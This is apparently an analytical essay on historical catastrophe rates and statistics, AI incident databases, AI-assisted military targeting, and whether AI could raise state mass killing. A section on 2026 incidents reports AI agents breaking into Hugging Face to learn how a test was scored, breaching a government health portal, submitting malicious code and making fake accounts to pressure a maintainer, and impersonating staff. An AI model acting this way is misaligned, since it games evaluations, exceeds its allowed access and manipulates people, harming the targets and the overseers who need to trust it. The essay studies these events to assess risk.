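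With a tail this heavy and no upper limit, the average death toll would be infinite. Since no war can kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb set the limit at the world population, then 7.2 billion. They transformed the death tolls so that the limit moved to infinity, fitted a standard curve for extreme events, and converted the result back. They call the average implied by the fitted curve the "shadow mean". It accounts for possible wars larger than any on record.

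For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled up to today's population, the average recorded toll is about 18 million, while the shadow mean is about 37 million. Records tend to fall short because the largest disasters are rare and often missing from them. Suppose a disaster that kills 100 million people happens once every thousand years on average, for a long-run toll of 100,000 deaths a year. About nine out of ten centuries will contain no such disaster, and a historian who studied one of them would put the toll at zero.

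Old death tolls are often unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much this affected their estimate of the tail. In each of 100,000 trials, they randomly removed up to 10 percent of the larger conflicts. The tail stayed heavy enough to imply an infinite average in more than 99 percent of the trials. It became lighter only when a trial happened to remove mostly the largest events, such as the world wars. Missing or misreported small wars therefore don't seriously affect the estimate, but it relies heavily on a few very large ones.

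### Is the calm since 1950 a real decline?

Large catastrophes became much less common after the middle of the twentieth century. On Steinhardt's longer list, the first half of the century had nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics. The second half had only China's famine, the Korean War and one epidemic. COVID-19 followed in 2019.

If the rate of famines had stayed the same, each of the ten would have been equally likely to fall in either half. The chance that at most one fell in the second half is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent. For six wars, the same calculation gives 7 in 64, or about 11 percent. So the decline in famines is hard to attribute to chance, and *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* suggests that better food production and storage explain it. The decline in wars could easily be due to chance, especially since people chose 1950 as the dividing line after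 seeing what happened.

The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes two camps in the debate about war. Steven Pinker and John Mueller argue on both sociological and statistical grounds that violence has declined. John Gray and Michael Mann reply that the statistics are partial and that violence has changed form. Mann adds that the "Long Peace" since 1945 applies to Western Europe and North America, and that the United States fought many wars elsewhere during that period.

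*Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* looks at a much longer period, using the historian Matthew White's list of the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities. The figures are deaths per 100,000 people per year:

| Century | Death rate | Deadliest event and its share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 98 | Conquests of Genghis Khan (90%) |
| 14th | 55 | Conquests of Timur (56%) |
| 15th | 21 | Conquests of Timur (29%) |
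| 16th | 30 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) |
| 17th | 105 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) |
| 18th | 33 | Famines in British India (34%) |
| 19th | 45 | Taiping Rebellion (36%) |
| 20th | 81 | Second World War (33%) |

The figures show no clear trend and are very uncertain. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, but another estimate is 11 to 15 million, which would cut the rate for the thirteenth century from 98 to about 40. The twentieth century would then be the second deadliest of the eight.

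Homicide rates in Europe have fallen a great deal since the Middle Ages, but deaths in the largest wars and atrocities may have offset much or all of that gain until at least the Industrial Revolution. The essay's suggested explanation is that stronger states suppressed everyday violence while making rare, extreme violence worse. If so, the state is a source of both safety and catastrophe, which supports part of the argument from history. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has homicide rates for most of the world before recent times.

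Cirillo and Taleb tested the idea of a Long Peace by measuring the gaps between large wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If such wars happen at random and at a constant rate, there is a 47 percent chance of going 70 years without one, so their absence since the 1950s would be unremarkable.

That average probably overstates the chance of such a long calm, because it covers 2,000 years, for most of which the world had far fewer people and historians missed more wars. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled death tolls to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years. With that gap, the chance of seventy quiet years is about 13 percent, which is stronger evidence of a decline but still far from proof.

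The gaps are also too uneven to fit a constant rate over the whole period. They average 93 years, so if the timing were random, a gap would typically differ from the average by about 68 years, but the actual figure is 114. However, Cirillo and Taleb report that large wars look random, with no trend, over the last 500 years, for which the records are better.

Clauset reached a similar conclusion in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated a world in which the risk of war never changed and found that it often produced both a violent period like 1914–45 and a long calm like the one that followed. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a trend. Clauset's data leave out civil wars and massacres within a country, so his result has little bearing on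 state killing.

None of this shows that the risk of war has stayed the same. In 2015, Cirillo and Taleb wrote that the data were "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence". Taleb went further in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), stating that the risk has not been decreasing. The earlier wording is better, because a test that could not detect a decline within 70 years cannot rule one out. Pinker's evidence about trade, democracy or changing attitudes has to be judged on its own merits.

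For the same reason, one bad year does not prove that the calm is over. The 76,500 civilians killed in one-sided violence in 2025 are about a hundredth of the number needed to qualify for Steinhardt's list today.

### What can zero past events tell us?

Forecasters often have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. If an event has probability *p* each year, the chance that it does not happen in *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* years without the event, one can say with 95 percent confidence that its yearly probability is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

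An email in Steinhardt's draft applies the rule to a third world war. There has been none in about 80 years of nuclear weapons, so the yearly risk is probably below 3/80, or 3.75 percent. This is weak reassurance, because a yearly risk of 3.75 percent would make a world war more likely than not within 25 years. The email also applies the rule to AI. No AI had destroyed humanity in the 13 months since Google announced its language model PaLM, so the upper limit on the risk was 3/13, or 23 percent a month. By December 2026 the limit had fallen to about 5 percent a month.

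These limits are high because the records are short, so they are not estimates of the actual risk. They also assume that the risk is constant, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months.

The rule also explains why a decline in war takes so long to confirm. A calm has to last about three times the average gap between wars before the chance of seeing one that long, if the rate of war hasn't changed, drops to 5 percent. That means about 105 years if the average gap is 35 years, and about 280 if it is 93.

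The comparison between technological accidents and war looks less decisive for the largest events than for total deaths. No accident since 1900 has killed 1 percent of humanity, but 126 years without one is consistent with a rate of up to 2.4 percent a year, slightly above Steinhardt's rate for wars, famines and epidemics combined. Two wars have reached that size in the same period. If such wars and accidents were equally common, there would be a one in four chance that both events were wars.

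Somewhat smaller events are better evidence. Since 1900, six wars have killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, and no technological accident has, unless COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If wars and accidents on this scale were equally common, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all six events were wars. If COVID-19 counts as an accident, the chance of at least six wars among the seven events rises to 1 in 16. The record therefore suggests that wars reach this scale more often than accidents do, but the evidence would be considerably weaker if COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan.

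The sizes of thousands of smaller accidents also show how quickly frequency falls as severity rises. But an accident that killed 1 percent of humanity today would kill more than 80 million people, over 350 times the highest estimate of the death toll of the Banqiao dam failure. Dams and factories cannot kill that many people however badly they fail, so their record is a poor guide to any technology that could.

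### Why survivors never see an extinction

Extinction raises a further problem. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have a 50 percent chance of dying out this century. About 500 will survive, and their historians will find no extinctions in their past. They would find the same thing if the risk had been one in a million. This is an observation selection effect, because only survivors can examine the historical record.

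If humans have survived for 200,000 years, the rule of three suggests that the yearly risk of natural extinction is below 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. A critic could object that, because of observer selection, we would see a record without extinction whatever the risk was.

We can check the result with evidence that depends less on human survival. Related human species and other mammals also faced asteroids, volcanoes and changes in climate, and we could be here to study their fossils even if most of them had died out quickly. The fossil record suggests that a species lasts about a million years on average, which fits a low natural risk. So selection probably does not distort the estimate badly. But this evidence covers only natural risks, so it cannot bound the danger from weapons or machines that people invented in the last century.

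Geological records can have a milder form of the same bias, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. A huge impact or eruption in the recent past might have prevented humans from evolving or surviving, so we should expect to find fewer such events in that period than their true frequency would produce.

Selection matters much less for the catastrophes in Steinhardt's ranking. After an event that kills 10 percent of humanity, 90 percent of people are left to record it. Even a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave half as many observers, so weighting by observers would make us underestimate its odds by a factor of about two. The near misses of the Cold War need some correction for this, but we can still learn from them.

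### Do past wars limit future ones?

The worst year of war in recent centuries killed about 0.3 percent of humanity, so extinction would require more than 300 times as many deaths. Some forecasters treat this gap as strong evidence of safety. In one extrapolation from yearly war deaths, the chance that war causes human extinction is about 6 in 100 trillion per year.

Defenders of such a calculation can reasonably argue that better weapons have not made it obsolete. Weapons have improved enormously since 1400, but war deaths as a share of the population show no clear trend, perhaps because defences improved too. By one estimate, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since 1962. Military spending fell as a share of the world economy between 1960 and 2000 and has been fairly steady since.

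The calculation is extremely sensitive to the shape of the tail. Extending Cirillo and Taleb's curve for unscaled deaths to a war that kills 99 percent of humanity gives a probability of about 1 in 40,000 per year, several hundred million times higher than the previous estimate. Both estimates are based on historical war deaths, but they differ so much because the data stop far short of extinction, and estimates beyond the data depend on which curve the forecaster chooses.

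Asteroids show how extrapolating from past death tolls can underestimate the risk of extreme events. In the past 200 years, asteroids have probably never killed as many as 800 people in one year. Extending a curve from those deaths would make an impact that killed a billion people look almost impossible. Craters and telescope surveys show that the risk of such an impact is small, but far higher than the curve would suggest.

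A defender of the war estimate replied that the extrapolation is more reliable for war than for asteroids, because the largest recorded death toll from war is only two and a half factors of ten below extinction, while the largest from asteroids is at least seven below. The defender added that a physical model also gives a tiny chance of extinction from asteroids and comets, about 2 in 100 trillion per year. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't address the objection, which was about a billion deaths rather than extinction.

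Cirillo and Taleb draw the opposite lesson from history. They argue that a modern war could spread around the world, while a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia, and that some states now have weapons that could kill a large part of humanity. If they are right, the worst wars of the past were limited partly by how far armies could reach, and that limit no longer exists.

Past wars are a reasonable guide to how often wars kill up to a few percent of humanity, because several have done so. They are not enough to estimate the probability of a war many times worse. That estimate requires evidence about the weapons, such as how many cities a nuclear exchange would destroy, how much the smoke would cool the climate, and how far an engineered disease would spread.

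## Deaths and incidents involving AI so far

The record of harm involving AI covers only a few years of heavy use and comes mostly from news reports. Two projects collect these reports on a large scale.

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020 and covers near misses as well as actual harm. Human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for a case to qualify. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, this review makes the records better but slower to appear, and they lean towards English-language media and high-profile cases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to search the news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

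The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of about 55 percent each year. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and laws set a high threshold for mandatory reporting. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also found that developers and users underreport incidents. The true number is surely higher, but the growth is harder to interpret. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD, so part of the rise probably comes from wider use of AI and more press coverage of it.

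One editor's research can also change the incident count. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and 15 of them were fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports about an election there had prompted a search of older local news, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search in almost any other country would probably find cases missing from the database.

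### Intentional and unintentional harm

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database and found some malicious intent in 8. They counted two of those because the software seemed hostile. One involved a video game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players.

That finding is now out of date. A later classification of 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's website labels 560 as unintentional (57 percent), 416 as intentional (42 percent) and 12 as neither. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, introduced in *How is AI harming us?*, labels about half of its 1,600 incidents intentional. According to the initiative, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

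Some of the increase since the 2021 review comes from a change of definition. Williams and Yampolskiy looked for malice, while the newer labels cover any harm that was an expected result of pursuing a goal. But cheap tools for faking video, voices and images must explain much of the increase, since around half of reported incidents now involve them.

Language models assign the MIT labels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. On questions of cause, including intent, every model matched the experts' joint verdict more often than the experts had matched each other. On the severity of harm, the experts' agreement with each other scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The split by intent therefore looks more reliable than any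 ranking by severity, though ten incidents is a very small sample.

The intentional half is weak evidence about governments, though someone defending the argument from history might cite it as evidence that people are more dangerous than faulty systems. Of the 988 incidents, 283 involve malicious actors, and 193 of those are fraud, scams or manipulation of particular people. Another 84 are large-scale disinformation, surveillance or influence. Governments play a bigger part in these, but private groups are active too.

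### Deaths from automation

The AI Incident Database gives each incident one entry, whatever its size. The batch from May to July 2026 includes a missile strike that killed more than 150 people and a machine that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. Incident databases make it difficult to count deaths from AI and compare them with the historical death tolls. By 2024, only 214 incidents had been classified under the AI Incident Database's most detailed harm scheme, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

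The deadliest accidents that might count as AI incidents involved software that few engineers would now call AI. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights, the sensor was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had not mentioned the system in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

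MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. If it counts as AI, so should the software behind many earlier accidents. Excluding such software leaves far fewer accidental deaths that investigators have firmly linked to AI, most of them on roads.

In 2024, US safety regulators reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Tesla's Autopilot in foreseeable ways. Volunteers who track press reports have counted several dozen deaths. Even if the true number is ten times higher, it is a tiny fraction of the 1.19 million road deaths each year. These counts also leave out anyone whom automation saved. A research group funded by American insurers estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end collisions.

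Some of these accidents involved negligence. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) calls a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if somebody could have. It classes the failure of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as negligent. The car's software dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. The Banqiao dam failure is similarly difficult to separate from negligence, because officials had overruled a hydrologist's warning.

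A failure to warn people could account for more deaths than all the crashes. The batch from mid-2026 includes Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 53,000 people there. If a warning would have saved even 1 percent of them, the failure led to over 500 deaths, more than both Boeing crashes combined. But most of those people would have had no warning system a few years earlier, so it seems odd to say the software killed them.

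### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) reports three deaths after an update to ChatGPT and attributes them to manipulative and overly supportive replies that reinforced users' delusions. The entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence. The AI Incident Database lists other suicides that families blame on chatbots, including the suicide of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents are suing in California. It also lists killings in which the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

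As with the later deaths from Bhopal, it is hard to tell which people would have died anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With so many vulnerable users, some would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and it may have dissuaded others. The lawsuits describe some very troubling conversations, but a net death toll cannot be calculated from them.

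### AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

AI has probably played a part in more deaths in war than anywhere else, but nobody has a reliable number.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as possible targets and that about 10 percent of its choices were known errors. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. They also said that someone might spend only 20 seconds checking each target, and that commanders had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

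Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths since October 2023, without separating civilians from fighters. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those deaths followed an AI recommendation.

Even a good estimate would mix several kinds of death. Militants killed in these strikes count as battle deaths. Rummel's definition of democide also excludes civilians killed in an attack aimed mainly at a military target, although it is debatable whether that describes a strike expected to kill 20 civilians and one junior militant. Civilians an army kills on purpose count as victims of democide whether or not software selected them. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a conclusion Israel rejects. How to classify many of the deaths therefore depends on a dispute about intent, and knowing exactly what Lavender did would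 not settle it.

The United States has been more open about its use of AI against Iran, in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said American forces had more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and called all of them legitimate, despite press reports of destroyed civilian buildings.

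Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Former officials told O'Connor the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Although officers had presumably prepared many of them in advance, at that pace humans may do little fresh checking before they decide.

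### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Tolls in other reports range from about 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children.

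Responsibility was disputed at first. On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. The next day, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. By 12 March, the United States had opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

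The missiles seem to have hit the location officers chose, but the building there had been misidentified. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed and the military had not properly updated its intelligence record. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying the place as a school.

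Accounts differ over how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Erfan (2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes too far because the officials Bloomberg cited blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

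The staff cuts affected people whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's centre for protecting civilians. The centre had lost most of its staff and scrapped a database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

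Maven's accuracy is a less convincing explanation. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures are old, and they measure whether software can recognise objects in images. A system that recognised every building correctly could still have relied on an outdated record of how this one was used.

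American forces also made deadly targeting mistakes before they relied so heavily on AI. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians, including seven children. Some targeting experts think more automation could have helped at Minab, because software could check each target against public maps and flag anything that looked wrong.

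The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but Congress has had trouble getting them. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted a first version of the investigation in April. Lawmakers said Central Command had held it since then, according to KEYT. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July. The findings were still unpublished when O'Connor wrote about the war on 26 November. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

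The Minab strike doesn't fit either side of the historical comparison. If officers believed they were attacking a military site, the deaths are not democide under Rummel's definition, unless someone ignored the warnings recklessly enough to amount to intent. The United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but carelessness about a target can also break the laws of war, so this finding does not settle whether the deaths were democide. The strike is also not a typical AI accident, since the government was using AI to help it kill people, and the main error may have been in a record that humans kept. The closest case is an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Minab should go on a separate line for the same reason.

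On the public evidence, people seem to have caused the error, and a fast, AI-assisted process failed to catch it. It is still unknown whether analysts with more time would have noticed the school.

### AI agents that misbehaved in 2026

Several AI systems acted against the wishes of their developers or users in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

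Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm. In late October, agents run by a safety-testing company tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff, according to the AI Incident Database.

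None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. The harm consisted of security breaches, exposed data and the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

Misalignment incidents are also unusually well documented for harms of this size, because developers and safety institutes test AI systems for misbehaviour and publish some of what they find. A secret police force that uses AI to find dissidents has no reason to report it. Misalignment may therefore be overrepresented among reported incidents, compared with state misuse.

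### Why incidents and deaths give different rankings

| Cause | Known deaths | AI's role | Was the harm intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Few, if any | Usually clear | Yes, by criminals |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | 346 | Fixed-rule software acting on a faulty sensor | No |
| Driver assistance | Probably dozens | Shared with inattentive drivers | No |
| Chatbot conversations | At least three reported, with more alleged in lawsuits | Disputed | Usually not |
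| Targeting in Gaza | Unknown share of more than 70,000 | Disputed | Yes for militants, disputed for civilians |
| Minab school strike | About 157 | Disputed | The attack was, but apparently not on a school |
| Misbehaving agents in 2026 | None | Clear | Not by developers |

Fraud ranks near the top by number of incidents but near the bottom by deaths, and the reverse is true of military targeting. In the batch from mid-2026, 27 entries cover scams, one covers the Minab strike, and another covers a misidentified photograph of the graves in Minab.

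The death counts give some support to the argument from history, since a plausible estimate for Gaza alone could exceed all the accidental deaths in the table. But that result depends on treating AI as a cause whenever an army uses it to help choose a target. Israel and the United States would have bombed Gaza and Iran without AI, so the relevant number is how many more people died because AI was used, which nobody has measured.

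Neither ranking is much help in judging the risk of catastrophes, because the record is too short. Even if AI accidents that killed a million people happened once every 50 years on average, there would be about a 92 percent chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The same is true of governments using AI to kill a million people.

The agent incidents are more useful as near misses, like the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War, because they show how a system behaves before anyone dies. To calculate a rate from them, researchers also need to know how often agents could have misbehaved but didn't. METR's investigation, a rare case with both numbers, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents had been communicating on a shared message board, so their choices were not independent, and the episode is closer to one observation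 than to 1,200.

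## Whether AI would raise the rate of state killing

A base rate helps with forecasting only while its causes last. Since 1990, about 1.25 state mass killings have begun each year. That rate reflects the threats governments faced and the soldiers, police and records they had. AI could change all of these, so the rate could rise or fall.

To kill on a large scale, a government must find its victims, get someone to kill them, keep others from interfering and hold on to power afterwards. It must also want to kill on that scale, and most governments never want to. Much of the political science on the subject is about why some governments do.

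### What leads governments to kill

The six conditions in Harff's model, measured a year before the killing began, each raised the odds that an internal war or regime collapse would lead to genocide or politicide:

| Condition | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 |
| Little trade with other countries | 2.6 |
| Ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
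| Ideology that justifies persecuting certain groups | 2.6 |
| A lot of political upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 |

A country in crisis with none of the six conditions had a 2.8 percent chance of genocide or politicide. Autocracy alone raised the chance to about 9 percent, and all six conditions raised it to 90 percent. These estimates are rough because the data include only 35 genocides and politicides, and the confidence interval for the 90 percent figure runs from 66 to 98 percent. *New Lessons Learned* (Hazlett 2011) found that the model gave no usable forecast without adjustments, and cast doubt on two of the conditions, earlier genocide and a minority elite.

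Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, found 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries, going back to 1820. They divided each country's history into decades, and about 17 percent of these included a mass killing. The chance was about 11 percentage points lower, or roughly two-thirds, when a country had a perfect democracy score throughout the decade. Once the researchers allowed for income, smaller improvements in democracy made no clear difference. Mass killings were most frequent in the second-richest quarter of the sample and rarest in the richest quarter. The researchers warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, and they left out Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Rwanda in 1994 because data were missing.

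This seems to contradict Rummel's *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (1995), which argues that a regime's power explains democide better than anything else, with involvement in war or rebellion second. But Rummel was mainly explaining how many people died. In Easterly and colleagues' data, the most democratic quarter of the sample accounts for only 0.1 percent of the deaths. Democracy may therefore do more to limit the size of mass killings than to prevent them.

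Valentino (2001), in *Final solutions*, put more weight on individual leaders. He studied eight cases, including Nazi Germany, Guatemala and Afghanistan, and concluded that a small group of political or military leaders usually starts a mass killing to solve a problem, often without active support from the wider society. But all eight cases ended in mass killing, so we cannot tell from them how often leaders wanted to kill but found nobody willing to help.

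AI has no obvious effect on most of Harff's conditions, such as which ethnic group runs a country. The main exception is the type of government, so AI's effect on the rate of state killing depends largely on whether it helps autocrats take and keep power.

### Finding the victims

Governments could find their victims long before computers existed. Rwandan identity cards stated each person's ethnicity, and militiamen checked them at roadblocks. In the occupied Netherlands, where officials kept a thorough population register, the Nazis killed about three-quarters of the country's Jews, compared with about a quarter in France. The register contributed to that difference, though historians give several other reasons for it.

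AI would add more to a government's ability to identify victims where no official record already labels them. For example, a government could use AI to combine phone records, messages and camera footage and guess who supports a banned party. This would make politicide in particular easier.

Better information could also save lives, because governments often kill widely when they can't tell who their enemies are. Harff notes that several Latin American regimes killed politically inactive friends and relatives of left-wing activists. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found mass killing significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and depend on civilians for food and shelter, so armies attack the civilians. An army that could pick out the guerrillas might kill hundreds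 of people instead of tens of thousands. But if it wants to cut off the guerrillas' supplies, it will target the villagers who feed them, and better data will help it find more of those villagers.

Anita Gohdes tested part of this in *Repression Technology* (2020), using records of killings in the Syrian civil war. The government's violence was more targeted where people had more internet access, apparently because the government could monitor what they did online, and more indiscriminate where access was limited. This is good evidence that surveillance changes who is killed, but much weaker evidence about how many, since targeted killings can also add up to a very large total.

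### Finding people willing to kill

According to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022), most people avoid physically harming others, even when this leaves them worse off, and soldiers often struggle to fire at an enemy who is trying to kill them. Some of the best-known evidence for this is weak. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat, but later historians doubted that he had collected the data. Trauma among people who have killed is much better documented.

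Governments have mostly overcome this reluctance through persuasion, and even the most powerful totalitarian regimes needed a lot of willing help. Leader Maynard reports that only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed unwillingly, under threat of death. The rest came to see the killing as necessary or even admirable, because their leaders described the victims as dangerous criminals and said killing them was the only way to keep the country safe.

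*Populectomy.ai* treats this need for help as the main thing that prevents mass killing. It argues that large societies exist because killing many people takes many collaborators, who would rather not be killed themselves, so cooperation is safer for everyone. According to this argument, that protection would disappear if machines could do the killing. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on military technology and political power, raises the concern that robot soldiers would obey orders that human soldiers would refuse. It compares using them to the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control.

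Rwanda is the best reason to doubt that a shortage of killers often holds governments back. The 1994 genocide killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, largely with machetes, clubs and small arms. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part, or one for every 2.5 to 5 victims. The organisers recruited these participants within weeks through radio, local officials and existing militias. When the commander of a police battalion in German-occupied Poland told his roughly 500 men in 1942 that they could opt out of shooting the Jews of Józefów, about a dozen did so at first.

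Governments have also long been able to kill thousands of people with very few soldiers. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people in a day. If a lack of willing killers were the usual obstacle to state killing, such attacks by governments on their own people should have become much more common once air forces existed.

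An automated force would still remove a check on killing in cases where soldiers do refuse. Leaders would no longer have to persuade soldiers to kill civilians, but they would still have to decide that the killing was justified or useful, and they would have to trust the machines. In 2026, several AI agents acted against the wishes of the companies that built them, so a ruler who armed such agents would be taking a serious risk.

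### Preventing resistance

Refusal by soldiers seems to matter most when a government faces peaceful crowds. In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (2018), Perkoski and Chenoweth studied 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 that sought to overthrow a government, secede, or expel a colonial or occupying power. The government carried out a mass killing in 132 of them, or 43 percent. The rate was 68 percent for violent uprisings (92 of 135) and 23 percent for mainly nonviolent ones (40 of 173).

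Some of that gap probably reflects the kinds of government that provoke armed revolt. But Perkoski and Chenoweth also found that when a nonviolent movement won over part of the armed forces, the odds of mass killing fell by as much as 88 percent. In Serbia in 2000, police and soldiers ignored orders to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević step down. Many said they couldn't bring themselves to use force on fellow citizens who posed little threat.

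Robots would not feel that way. This is the strongest evidence that automated forces would increase state killing, though the 88 percent figure is the most favourable and may exaggerate the effect, because soldiers are more likely to defect from a regime that is already collapsing and may be unable to organise a massacre anyway.

A government with good enough surveillance might never face mass protests. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and even more informants in a country of 16 million people. It ruined many lives but killed very few people compared with the regimes in Rummel's tables. AI could provide similar surveillance without the informants. But North Korea also watches its people very closely, and Perkoski and Chenoweth list it among the 11 countries with a mass killing under way in 2010.

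Studies of digital repression give mixed support to the idea that surveillance replaces violence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) found that digital surveillance in China led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods. So officials seem to have used surveillance at least partly as a substitute for concessions rather than for force.

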